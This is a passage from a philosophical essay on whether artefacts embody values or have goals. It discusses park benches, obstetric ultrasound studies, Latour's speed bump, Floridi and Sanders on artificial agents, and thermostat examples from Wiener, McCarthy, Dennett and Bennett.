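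The boundaries between the terms are vague. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of Davis's book describes the terms as a "porous continuum", and two observers might well disagree about whether a narrow seat discourages a broad person or refuses them. A researcher could make some of these judgements more exact by using Warren's method to measure which hip widths fit between the armrests, but legitimacy would be harder to measure.

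The scheme does not by itself refute the view that technology is neutral. Davis told Laddapong that her book starts from the assumption that technologies embody human values. A neutralist could use all six terms to describe the bench's effects and still insist that the values belong to the council that ordered it.

### Klenk's account of embodied value

The philosopher Michael Klenk argues for what Davis assumes. On his account, an artefact embodies a value if and only if it gives certain people, in certain conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome or to oppose. The value is positive if there is reason to welcome the ability and negative if there is reason to oppose it. An AK-47 embodies a negative value because it enables people to kill easily.

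Klenk developed this account as an alternative to van de Poel and Kroes's, on which a dike embodies safety partly because people designed it for safety. He thinks their account makes values too hard to discover, since many different intentions could lead to the same design. A designer may choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch. Design documents can help identify the intention, but a manufacturer may later copy the object exactly with different aims. Klenk also objects that an account based on a thing's original purpose cannot explain how its embodied value changes when people use it differently, since the original purpose stays the same.

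Suppose one council installs a bench with armrests to help older people stand up, and another installs an identical bench to keep people from sleeping on it. If the designers shared their council's aim, van de Poel and Kroes would have to say that only the second bench embodies exclusion. For Klenk, the benches embody the same values if their surroundings are also the same. His verdict fits the situation of someone who needs somewhere to lie down, who is equally badly off with either bench. It does not capture that the second council did something worse than the first, but we can say so without claiming that the benches embody different values.

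On Klenk's account, Robert Moses's bridges would embody exclusion if they kept bus passengers away from the parkways, even if Moses only wanted to save money. Historians could then study buses and roads to settle whether the bridges embody exclusion, without knowing anything about his motives.

A neutralist may object that only the act, such as killing or resting, is good or bad, and not the object that makes it possible. Klenk answers that making an act possible can have value of its own. He compares an affordance with a person's disposition to tell the truth, which seems valuable for its own sake and not only when the person acts on it. He also argues that an object has an affordance even if no one ever uses it, just as a thing can be red when nobody is looking at it.

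The comparison with colour helps show that affordances are real, but the comparison with truthfulness is less convincing. We admire a truthful disposition partly because it belongs to someone's character, and a rifle has no character. A neutralist could accept that a rifle affords killing but say this is bad only because it may lead to deaths. Klenk needs a further argument that enabling people to kill is bad in itself.

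His definition is also incomplete in two ways. It specifies whether an embodied value is positive or negative, but not which value it is, such as safety or fairness. It also covers only abilities that an artefact gives people, whereas the armrests take one away. Davis's "refuse" could fill the second gap, since there can be as much reason to oppose removing an ability as to welcome adding one.

### Too many affordances

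Every object affords indefinitely many actions. Gibson observed that a stone could be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or the weight on a pendulum. If each possible action gave an object a value, a new version of Pitt's "too many values" argument would apply.

Klenk discusses a comic film in which a murderer spends years killing a man with a spoon. A spoon does afford killing, but it would be absurd to conclude that it is as bad as an AK-47. Klenk suggests grading affordances by how many people the object would enable to perform the action, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are. By these criteria, the rifle affords killing to a high degree and the spoon hardly at all. On a later version of the affordance account, we should also grade affordances by their force, much as Davis does, and count only those that are meaningful to people.

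This deals with the spoon, but Klenk admits that he cannot define "normal" without making value judgements. If a council counts only people who sit for ten minutes as normal users, the bench seems blameless because its armrests do them no harm, but it does not seem blameless if normal users include everyone who spends the day in the park. We therefore cannot use the account to determine the bench's value until we have decided whose abilities count, which is a large part of what people are arguing about.

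It may be better not to assign each artefact a single value. We could say that the bench is good for people with weak knees and bad for people who need to lie down, and give the reasons in each case. The bench would then have several values, but few enough to be useful. A council could use such a list to choose between designs, for example by putting armrests only at the ends, where they would still help people stand up.

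### Cliffs and fallen trees

Natural objects have affordances too. A rock ledge can be as good a seat as a chair, and a cliff edge affords falling off. Gibson refused to divide the environment into natural and artificial parts, since people make artefacts from natural materials and use both in the same way. If affording a bad fall is enough to embody a negative value, a cliff embodies one. This is awkward for Klenk, who criticises a possible defence of van de Poel and Kroes for blurring the line between technology and natural objects.

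Klenk could accept that cliffs embody values. The neutrality thesis is about artefacts, and it would still be false even if natural objects had values too. Gibson would probably have agreed up to a point, since he wrote that physics may be value-free but "ecology is not", though he was thinking of benefit and injury to animals. A cliff can be dangerous without anything being morally wrong with it, so this reply makes the conclusion easier to reach but also weaker.

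Another reply is to appeal to design again, as with the speed bump and the fallen tree. But this gives up Klenk's claim that we can ignore designers when we ask what an artefact embodies. Miller's Values-Principle would draw the line differently again, because it depends on whether a feature has any other reasonable justification, and helping people to stand up is a good reason for armrests.

A more promising answer is to separate value from responsibility. Klenk can say that the bench and the cliff are both bad for certain people, but that only the bench has a maker who may be responsible for that. Officials could also be responsible in the cliff's case if they built a path along its edge without a fence. On this view, being value-laden no longer distinguishes artefacts from natural objects. Designers still have a reason to ask, before they build a product, what it will enable people to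 do, and which people.

### Why an affordance is not a goal

A door handle affords grasping because its size and shape fit a hand. Someone who wants to open the door has a goal, but the handle would afford grasping even if nobody wanted to open it. Koffka wrote that a door handle "wants to be grasped", and Davis's terms also describe artefacts as if they could ask and refuse, but neither way of speaking gives a reason to think that a handle has a goal.

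The armrests on the bench do not try to keep anybody awake, either. Like a seat belt, the bench shows neither persistence nor plasticity, and it does not respond if a tired man lies on the grass instead. The council may well have a goal, just as Heidegger's hammer gets its purpose from the person who needs shelter. Latour's idea that designers write "scripts" into objects also describes what designers expect of users, and does not attribute expectations to the objects.

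Some objects with affordances behave in goal-directed ways. An automatic door may reopen when someone is standing in its path, so it adjusts to what people do. But the door does not afford passage because of this adjustment, since a hole in the wall affords passage too.

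## Obstetric ultrasound and how devices shape decisions

Peter-Paul Verbeek's theory of mediation holds that a device can change what people perceive and which decisions they think they have to make. He applies it to the gun and its holder and, in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (2008), to the routine pregnancy scan, in which a machine turns reflected sound waves into a picture of the fetus.

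The scan is a useful case because it seems harmless. Doctors want the information, parents generally enjoy the experience, and nobody suspects the designers of bad motives. Researchers in Denmark and the United States have also studied what people do after a scan, so we can compare the theory with evidence.

Verbeek builds on the work of Don Ihde, who distinguished several relations between a user, a technology and the world. People look through glasses and soon stop noticing them, but they look at a scan, and somebody has to interpret the grey shapes on the screen. Ihde calls this a hermeneutic relation. Parents cannot check the picture against the fetus, as they could check a photograph of a friend, so their idea of the fetus depends heavily on how engineers chose to turn echoes into an image. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Verbeek refined Ihde's idea of mediation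 and added a moral dimension to it. Unlike Heidegger's enframing, mediation differs from one device to the next.

### Person, patient and decision

Verbeek argues that the scan makes the fetus look like a separate person. A fetus less than ten centimetres long can appear as large as a newborn, and it seems to float in space because the picture leaves out the mother's body. Many parents put the first scan in the baby album. Later in pregnancy, parents can learn the sex of the fetus and start using a name.

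The scan also presents the fetus as a patient. When Verbeek was writing, Dutch couples could have scans at 10 to 12 weeks and at 20 weeks. At the first, the practitioner measured the fold at the back of the fetus's neck, because a thick fold is a sign that Down's syndrome is more likely. At the second, the practitioner looked for defects. Dutch law allowed abortion under certain conditions until the 24th week.

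Parents who learn that the risk is high have to decide whether to have an amniocentesis, in which a doctor takes fluid from the womb with a needle. Verbeek puts the risk of miscarriage from this test at about 1 in 250. If the test confirms the syndrome, they have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. In Verbeek's phrase, "expecting a child" becomes "choosing a child". Refusing the scan is also a choice, and where nearly everyone has the scan, other people may think couples who refuse it are irresponsible. Even a couple who only want to know the due date will find it hard not to study the practitioner's face for signs of a problem.

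Verbeek does not predict what parents will decide. The scan may encourage abortion by revealing a disease, or discourage it by strengthening the parents' attachment. His claim that the scan turns parents into decision-makers could therefore be true whether abortions rise, fall or stay the same. Every new option has this effect to some extent. When a new bus route opens, people who stay at home could have taken the bus. The claim is more interesting here because the decision is so serious and, as Verbeek says, many couples never asked to make it. Whether the scan changes what people decide is a separate, empirical question.

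### Down's syndrome births in Denmark

In September 2004 the Danish National Board of Health recommended offering every pregnant woman a first-trimester risk assessment for Down's syndrome. Before this, doctors had offered diagnostic tests mainly to women aged 35 or over and to others with a known risk. The new assessment combined the woman's age, a blood test and an ultrasound measurement of the fetus's neck fold. Women with a risk above a cut-off, such as 1 in 300, could then have an amniocentesis or a similar test on cells from the placenta.

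Ekelund, Jørgensen and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of a new national screening policy for Down's syndrome in Denmark*, used national registers to compare the years before and after the new policy. Of about 65,000 children born in Denmark each year, between 55 and 65 had Down's syndrome from 2000 to 2004. The number fell to 31 in 2005 and 32 in 2006. A diagnosis does not by itself prevent a birth, so the fall implies that most couples who received one ended the pregnancy.

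The study has no comparison group, but the number fell just as the programme spread from nine of Denmark's fifteen counties in January 2005 to the whole country by June 2006, so the programme was probably the main cause. How much the scanner contributed is harder to determine. The device was not new, since about a fifth of pregnant women had already had the neck measurement in 2000, but public hospitals began offering the assessment to everyone, free of charge.

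From the mothers' ages, Ekelund and colleagues estimated that without prenatal testing, 121 children with Down's syndrome would have been born in 2000 and 135 in 2006. Earlier testing had already reduced births to about half the expected number before the national programme began, and the programme then halved them again.

The Danish figures for Down's syndrome combine the effects of the scan and the blood test, but doctors can detect spina bifida, in which the spine does not close properly, with ultrasound. *Ultrasound in Prenatal Diagnostics and Its Impact on the Epidemiology* of spina bifida reports that Danish doctors found 219 of 234 cases before birth between 2008 and 2015. The study attributes the difference between Denmark and Sweden, where fewer people accept ultrasound screening, to Denmark's national programme. This again suggests that a scanner has the most effect when a health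 service offers scans to everybody.

Verbeek worries that by having a scan, couples accept the risk of losing a healthy fetus in exchange for certainty. But in Denmark, the number of invasive tests fell from 7,524 in 2000 to 3,510 in 2006, partly because fewer women had one just because of their age. Screening meant that some women had to decide whether to have a risky test, but it also gave many older women a reason to avoid one.

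The parents' convictions also mattered. In 2006 about one in ten women whose assessment showed a high risk did not have an invasive test. But convictions do not fully explain the differences between countries. *Explaining variation in Down's syndrome screening uptake* compares the Netherlands, where fewer than 30 per cent of women had the screening, with England (74 per cent) and Denmark (more than 90 per cent). The three countries had similar health systems and abortion laws, and the study considers individual values alone unlikely to explain such a gap. It points to the extra cost of the screening. A Dutch couple who declined had still made a decision, as Verbeek would point out, but the scanner did not determine what they chose.

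### Looking at the scan before an abortion

Danish scans came with a risk estimate and an offer of further tests, so we can learn little from the births about the effect of the image itself. Abortion clinics provide a more direct test, because they usually scan patients anyway, and some patients look at the screen while others don't. If the image makes a fetus seem like a person, we might expect women who look to decide against an abortion more often.

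Gatter, Kimport and colleagues (2014), in *Relationship Between Ultrasound Viewing and Proceeding to Abortion*, analysed the records of 15,168 pregnancies at Planned Parenthood Los Angeles in 2011. Staff offered every patient the chance to see her scan, and 42.5 per cent accepted. When the woman viewed her scan, 98.4 per cent of pregnancies ended in abortion, compared with 99.0 per cent when she did not.

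Staff had also asked the women how they felt about their decision. Among those who were confident and clear about it, the researchers found no significant link between looking and continuing the pregnancy. They did find a link among the 7.4 per cent who were less certain or had mixed feelings. Measured in odds, it was about three times as strong as among the confident women. The confidence interval, from 1.18 to 8.73, is wide because only 187 women in the whole study continued their pregnancies.

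These women chose whether to look, so some may have looked because they were already thinking of changing their minds. A Wisconsin law reduced this problem by requiring clinics, from July 2013, to place the image in the patient's line of sight and describe it to her, although she could close her eyes. *Evaluating the impact of a mandatory pre-abortion ultrasound viewing law* (Upadhyay, Kimport and colleagues, 2017) compared 5,342 patient charts from one Milwaukee clinic for the year before the law took effect and the year after.

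| Group | Share who saw the image | Continued the pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, chose to look | All | 104 of 6,450 (1.6%) |
| Los Angeles, chose not to look | None | 83 of 8,718 (1.0%) |
| Wisconsin, year before the law | 61.3% | 228 of 2,625 (8.7%) |
| Wisconsin, year after the law | 90.9% | 284 of 2,533 (11.2%) |

The rise in Wisconsin remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, and the increase in viewing accounted for it. If viewing caused the entire rise, roughly one in twelve of the additional women who looked continued the pregnancy as a result. That estimate is probably too high, because fewer women qualified for financial help in the second year, and those who had to pay the whole cost had about five times the odds of continuing. A separate analysis of the monthly figures found no significant effect of the law, though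 it may have covered too few months to detect a small one.

The two studies also disagree about who is affected. In Wisconsin, the share of women who continued their pregnancies rose from 7.1 to 9.6 per cent among those who were firm in their decision, but barely changed among the small group who were uncertain or whose certainty was not recorded. It is therefore too early to conclude that the picture affects only undecided people. Uncertainty mattered much more than the law, as uncertain women had about six times the odds of continuing.

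Upadhyay and colleagues also interviewed 23 patients, of whom 19 had looked at the image. Most of those said it had no effect on their decision. Two, both unsure beforehand, said it had helped them decide to continue the pregnancy. Five others became more certain about the abortion or were affected only for a time. One of these five remembered thinking "it's just a sac, that's it" when she saw the kind of image that Verbeek says turns a fetus into a person.

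Verbeek could fairly reply that a hermeneutic relation always leaves room for interpretation, and that an early scan looks less like a baby than a later one. But then we cannot work out an image's effect from its features alone. Kimport, Weitz and Foster (2014) found that viewing had no single emotional effect, and that state rules and clinic policies influenced how women responded. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* argues on philosophical grounds that mandatory viewing laws force women to regard the fetus as a being for whom they are responsible. If so, the legislature does the forcing with the help of a scanner, since women in Los Angeles could decline to look.

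The evidence supports Verbeek's account of the fetus as a patient better than his account of it as a person. In Denmark, a risk estimate combined with a free test and legal abortion was followed by a large change in births. The ultrasound image alone seems to change few decisions among women who have already gone to a clinic for an abortion. It may matter more to parents who want a child, but neither American study covers them.

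### Latour's speed bump

Bruno Latour, a French sociologist, made the bolder claim that devices can change people's goals. In his example of the speed bump, as the course provider FutureLearn explains it, a driver who ought to slow down for the safety of pedestrians instead slows down to protect the car's suspension. Engineers use a lump of concrete to do the job of a traffic sign or a police officer, and Latour calls this delegation.

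Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, suggests finding out what people have delegated to an object by imagining what they would have to do without it. Without a speed bump, for example, an officer might have to stand by the road day and night. Latour calls the behaviour that the object in turn imposes on people "prescription". He thinks sociologists who study only people will never understand how societies hold together, because people have delegated "values, duties, and ethics" as well as physical work to things.

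Delegation describes well why the speed bump is there, but it is less clear that anyone has delegated ethics. An officer could wave an ambulance through, but the bump slows every vehicle. And a driver who brakes only to save the suspension has not become more considerate. The engineers have built something that produces the effect of a moral rule, slower driving, without the officer's judgement or the driver's good will.

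Latour goes further in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope* (1999). He uses "actant" for anything, human or not, that takes part in an action, and treats the action as belonging to all the actants together. He writes that the US Air Force flies, not the B-52 bomber, since flying also takes airports, launch pads and much else. He concludes that responsibility for an action must be shared among the actants. Brey (2005) calls this symmetry between humans and non-humans a hybrid position, because it rejects both the view that artefacts simply have agency and the view that people only attribute it to them.

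Latour's bomber example shows that people need many things in order to fly. But they also need air, and nobody would hold the air partly responsible for a bombing raid, so Latour needs another reason to count the runway as an agent. He says that non-human agents can have goals too, though engineers prefer to call these functions. But a function is not a goal, since a speed bump does nothing to restore itself when lorries wear it flat.

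### Where Verbeek stops short

Verbeek accepts much of this. He writes that moral agency is "distributed over both humans and technological artifacts", and that moral intentions belong to people and technologies in association. But he does not claim that a scanner has intentions when nobody is using it. He also attributes only to people the ability to take a stance towards the influences on them and change how those influences work.

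Verbeek draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who saw ethics partly as a way of shaping oneself, and concludes that freedom does not require the absence of outside influence. A couple can use ultrasound only to find out the due date, or learn the risk to prepare for a disabled child while refusing amniocentesis. They can also have every test, provided they do so deliberately, or refuse scans altogether.

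This is sensible advice, but it is hard to reconcile with Verbeek's account of agency. The philosopher Aaron Smith had argued that a human "prime mover" is always behind an action, even if that person is hard to find. Verbeek rejects this view because he thinks it underrates technology. Yet when a couple think about the scan's influence and decide to limit it, only the couple are thinking and deciding. The scan gave them the occasion to do so, but that does not make it a partner in the decision.

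### Floridi and Sanders on agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders defend the idea of an artificial moral agent in a different way. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they argue that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features that an observer takes into account. At a given level, an agent must meet three conditions:

- *Interactivity.* It and its environment can act on each other.
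- *Autonomy.* It can change its state without an immediate outside cause.
- *Adaptability.* Its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no beliefs, feelings or intentions. A spam filter that learns from what its user deletes could meet the conditions for agency. If it starts to discard emails from a hospital, it causes harm that perhaps no programmer foresaw.

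Floridi and Sanders separate accountability, which means being the source of a good or bad action, from responsibility, which makes praise and blame appropriate. They do not want to blame the filter. People can regard a search-and-rescue dog as the source of a good deed without supposing that it understands morality. Similarly, engineers can correct, disconnect or delete a harmful program without blaming it. This view is attractive in practice because people can deal with the harm before they have found a culprit, or when there is none.

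The account does not support Latour's view of the speed bump, which has neither autonomy nor adaptability. An ordinary scanner that applies fixed formulas to its measurements would also lack adaptability. Another difficulty is that the filter may be adaptable at one level of abstraction and not at another, since an observer who can see the code may regard its learning as only the operation of a fixed rule. Floridi and Sanders accept this and think the purpose of the inquiry should determine the level. But we can already disconnect a harmful filter without calling it a moral agent, just as we close an unsafe bridge. The label adds little to this practice and may mislead people who associate moral agency with blame.

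### Changing people's options without acting

Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers, in *Artefacts Without Agency* (2009), try to explain the moral importance of artefacts without treating them as agents. They use the term "action scheme" for the actions open to a person in a situation and how attractive each one is. An artefact can add an action to the scheme or make an existing one more or less attractive. A speed bump, for example, makes driving fast less attractive. An ultrasound scan makes it possible to ask for a diagnosis, and may make it harder to wait calmly for the birth.

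On this view, people are responsible for what they do and also have a second-order responsibility for the options they create for others. A health minister who introduces screening leaves the decision to the couple, but is partly responsible for their having to make one and for the conditions in which they make it.

Peterson and Spahn regard artefacts as neutral tools. They reject Verbeek's claim about distributed agency and think that even Illies and Meijers concede too much. Peterson and Spahn are right that an artefact does not act merely because it affects what people do, but it does not follow that artefacts are neutral. A sea dike does not act either, and it may still embody the value of safety.

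The evidence on ultrasound fits the idea of action schemes well. Danish officials issued guidelines, counties paid for equipment and training, doctors explained the odds, and women accepted or declined the tests. The scanner's measurement changed the options at several of these stages. Calling the scanner an agent would not help predict how many women would accept screening, or explain why so many more did in Denmark than in the Netherlands.

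Action schemes do not capture everything that Verbeek describes. Two women may have the same options after a scan, but one sees a baby and the other a sac. Illies and Meijers could say that this changes how attractive each option is. But the change begins with what the woman perceives, and Verbeek is right to draw attention to that. His theory is most convincing as an account of how devices influence perception and choice, and he does not need the further claim that devices share in moral agency. That claim can also obscure who could change things. A couple who feel that a hospital rushed them from a scan into an amniocentesis can complain to the doctor who arranged it or the officials who wrote the guidelines.

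## The thermostat and the ascription of goals

Unlike a speed bump, a thermostat responds to its surroundings, turning the heating on when a room gets cold and off when it is warm enough. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a thermostat wants the room to be warm. If it does, it is hard to say which machines don't have wants, but if it doesn't, someone has to explain what it lacks.

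### The control loop

If someone sets a thermostat to 20°C, that temperature is the set point, and the error is the set point minus the measured temperature. John McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) describes a simple thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. Between these limits, in the switching band, it leaves the heating as it is. The table follows an imaginary room through one morning.

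| Time | Measured temperature | Error | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.00 | 17°C | +3 | Switches on |
| 7.40 | 20°C | 0 | Stays on |
| 7.55 | 21°C | −1 | Switches off |
| 8.30 | 20°C | 0 | Stays off |
| 9.10 | 19°C | +1 | Switches on |

At 20°C the heating is on in one row and off in another, because its state inside the band depends on which limit the room reached last. Without a band, the switch would click on and off constantly around 20°C. Engineers call this kind of control negative feedback, because the heating reduces the error that turned it on.

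### Purpose as negative feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. Wiener then wrote a short essay on this idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

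*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow 1943) classifies behaviour by what an observer can see from outside, whatever the object is made of. Behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings. It is active if the object supplies the energy, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if the object keeps correcting it according to how far it still is from the goal.

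These definitions exclude many machines. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock does not move towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose too, but someone can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how it works. A homing torpedo qualifies, and so does a thermostat, at least if we count the boiler as part of it, since the switch alone supplies no heat.

This account removes an old objection to talk of purposes, that a future result would have to cause the present action. In the thermostat, the present error causes the switching, and the room warms afterwards. The account also applies to failures. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, may spill a glass of water because the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, much as a machine that overcorrects swings about its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that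 the cerebellum mainly controls feedback in purposeful movement. Their only evidence was the analogy, but physiologists could test the suggestion.

Later writers on goal-directedness usually look for persistence and plasticity. *The Things We Do* similarly describes controlling consequences by varying one's actions despite unpredictable disturbances. A thermostat has a little of both. It shows persistence when someone opens a window and the heating runs for longer, and plasticity in that the room can reach 20°C from 5°C or from 15°C. But it can't cool the room on a hot day, and if the boiler breaks down it has no other way to warm it. If goal-directedness is a matter of degree, as Lee and McShea argue, a thermostat has some but not much.

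### Too many purposes, and goals that are not there

Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought the 1943 definitions admitted far too much. He pointed out that they count even a perfectly still object as "behaving" if the things around it move. He also complained that the 1943 essay never defines "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation, as a great many things do. Suppose a car with a jammed accelerator runs into a tree. On the 1943 definitions, the tree seems to have been the car's goal, because the car supplied its own energy and ended in a definite spatial relation to it.

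Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, answered Taylor with some irritation, writing that there was hardly anything in their paper "to which he does not emphatically object". They asked him to imagine a car that follows a man along a road to run him down, and to say what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a driver or a mechanism was steering. They also rebuked Taylor for not giving his own account of purpose, a rebuke he accepted as fair.

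Requiring negative feedback excludes the car that hits the tree, because the tree's position does not correct the car's path. But it still admits a toilet cistern, where a float closes the valve when the water is high enough. This seems harmless if "purposeful" means only "goal-directed". It is a more serious problem if the definition is meant to capture the kind of purpose a person has when reaching for a glass of water. The 1943 essay suggests the stronger reading, because it bases the idea of purpose on our awareness of voluntary action.

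A second difficulty is that people pursue things that do not exist. The essay defines a goal by a relation to another object or event, and requires signals from the goal to direct the behaviour at some time. But no signals reached medieval alchemists from the philosopher's stone, and none reach a cat waiting at an empty mousehole, an example the philosopher Israel Scheffler used to press this objection. Inventors of perpetual motion machines have a goal that nobody can reach, so we can't identify it from where their efforts end.

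A defender of the feedback theory could reply that a goal is an internal setting, like the thermostat's. If the boiler is broken, the room may never reach 20°C, but the switch stays closed and the dial still points to 20. The device compares signals from its thermometer with a setting it already has, so it needs no signals from a future warm room. But the setting would then have to stand for the outcome, so this reply explains purpose through representation. In the case of the cat, it seems to require something inside the animal that stands for a mouse, even though there is no mouse. That is a much larger claim than the essay's original one, which was meant to need only what an observer can see from outside.

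### McCarthy's three beliefs

McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was willing to ascribe beliefs as well as goals to machines. He writes *B*(*s*, *p*) for the claim that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. In his account, the simplest thermostat has only three possible beliefs, that the room is too hot, too cold or all right, and its one goal is a room that is all right. It has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

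He sets conditions on the beliefs we ascribe to a machine. They should be as consistent as possible and change sensibly as new observations come in. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than we need to explain what the machine does, so we ascribe none to a stone that never changes.

McCarthy calls ascribing a belief to a machine *legitimate* if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it makes the machine easier to understand, predict, repair or improve. He thinks ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but not very useful, because anybody can understand a thermostat without it. He admits that he chose the example partly to provoke people who thought talk of machine beliefs was sloppy.

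McCarthy does find some use in ascribing beliefs to thermostats. Thermostats measure temperature in different ways, and the three beliefs describe what they have in common better than any one mechanism does. The beliefs can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, McCarthy asked whether the thermostat there mistakenly believed it was cold or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken. A valve had stuck. Ascribing beliefs is more helpful with a large shared computer. If it won't run a user's program, a technician can check whether it believes the user has used up his quota or has just had a turn, while knowing surprisingly little about how the system works.

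The claim that the ascription is legitimate is harder to accept. If Anna believes that the room is too cold, she may fetch a jumper, warn a visitor or wonder whether the thermometer is wrong. From the same sentence about a thermostat, we can infer only that it will call for heat. McCarthy says that the thermostat need not understand the concept "too cold", and that the structure of the sentence belongs to our language. The sentence therefore expresses at most a small part of the information about the thermostat that it expresses about Anna. Its usefulness does not make it legitimate, because a description can be useful without being true. Sailors, for example, navigate well by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth.

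### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) had already asked when it makes sense to treat a machine as if it had beliefs. He uses a chess computer to distinguish three ways of predicting what something will do, which he calls stances. The table applies them to both machines.

| Stance | What one assumes | Chess computer | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
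| Physical | The laws of nature apply to its parts | It will not reply, because nobody has plugged it in | A bent contact will keep the heating off |
| Design | It works as its makers designed it | Its program, followed step by step, gives the next move | The switch will close at 19°C and open at 21°C |
| Intentional | It acts rationally, given its information and goals | It will not take the knight, because that would cost it a rook | It will turn the heating on, because it wants 20°C and believes the room is colder |

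The same person may take the physical stance to repair a chess computer, the design stance to improve its program and the intentional stance to play against it, choosing whichever is useful for the task. Dennett says that the best chess computers of the time had become too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent did better to work out the most reasonable move and expect the computer to make it. This prediction can fail, because the program may have a weakness that makes it choose a bad move.

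At this point Dennett claimed only that people could predict the computer's moves by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he thought it was a mistake to worry about whether it *really* had them. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

The intentional stance adds very little in the case of a thermostat. Someone who knows the design can predict exactly when the switch will close, whereas someone who knows only that the thermostat "wants the room at 20°C" cannot tell that the switch will stay open until the room cools to 19°C. The intentional description can also mislead. A person who wanted a warm room might light a fire or ring a plumber if the boiler broke, but the thermostat will do neither. Dennett himself says such talk is a handy and mostly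 harmless crutch for people who are not mechanically minded.

### A better-connected thermostat

Dennett admits that even the modest list of beliefs credits a thermostat with too much, since it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. It can only "believe" that some quantity is too high or too low. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train without any internal change if it were attached to other equipment.

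He then imagines engineers improving it step by step. They give it an eye that can recognise people shivering and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. They add some geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. It also chooses and buys fuel and checks the draught-proofing. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything else, because a machine that looks for shivering people and buys heating oil would be of little use for driving a train. Eventually its internal states have practically only one sensible interpretation, as beliefs about heat and about this room.

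Dennett uses the example to argue that there is no "magic moment" at which a control device begins to represent the world. A plain thermostat represents it in a very undemanding sense, a household robot would do so in a more demanding sense, and people do so in the most demanding sense. He adds that the difference of degree is enormous, so studying a thermostat teaches us very little about how a person works.

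This is a good argument against expecting a sharp boundary, but it gives less support to the claim that the plain thermostat has beliefs, because a man with one hair is still bald even though he differs only by degrees from a man with a full head of hair. The example also makes much of the difference depend on how a device is connected to its surroundings, which leaves open whether its states have meaning in their own right or only derive it from the people who installed it.

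### The lectern and the Martians

If successful prediction is enough for belief, even a lectern may have beliefs. While lecturing, Dennett suggested that his lectern might believe it was at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there. The resulting prediction, that the lectern will stay put, is always correct. Dennett answers that ascribing these beliefs and desires adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew the lectern would stay where it was and he chose them to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, ascribing beliefs gives us predictions that we often could not get in any other practical way.

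But this may only reflect our limitations. Robert Nozick asked Dennett to imagine Martians who could predict everything we do from the movements of particles. They would no more need to ascribe beliefs to us than engineers need to ascribe them to thermostats. Perhaps, then, we have beliefs only relative to observers who can't predict our behaviour from physics alone.

Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. Suppose a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians can predict every movement of her fingers on the telephone, but they do not understand what has happened unless they also see that countless other movements, by her or by somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market. Or suppose a woman on the telephone repeats that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to buy some wine. An ordinary listener can predict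 that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian would have to calculate every turn and near collision on the way, so the listener's success would look like magic to it. Dennett concludes that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective matter.

This is a strong answer when applied to people. Thermostats also share a pattern that someone could miss by studying one device particle by particle, since metal strips and electronic sensors can do the same job. But a design description already captures that pattern. "It closes the switch when the room is a degree too cold" applies to every thermostat of this kind, and adding that they want something reveals nothing more that they have in common.

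Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, turns this point into a rule. According to his "unity condition", we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when they unite episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it meets a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus and one response cover everything it does, so there is no reason to say that it wants food. We would have a reason to say so if the animal obtained food in many ways, prompted by many different sights and smells, and these episodes had nothing in common except that each movement was likely to bring it food.

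A thermostat fails the test for the same reason as the sea creature. Bennett's rule improves on Dennett's criterion because it explains why "wants" seems wrong here without relying on how clever the observer is. Bennett allows that the condition comes in degrees, but says that some things do not meet it at all. The rule does not discriminate against artefacts, since Dennett's improved thermostat, which might warm the room by buying oil, sealing a window or changing fuel, would have a much better claim to having goals.

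### Searle and Stich

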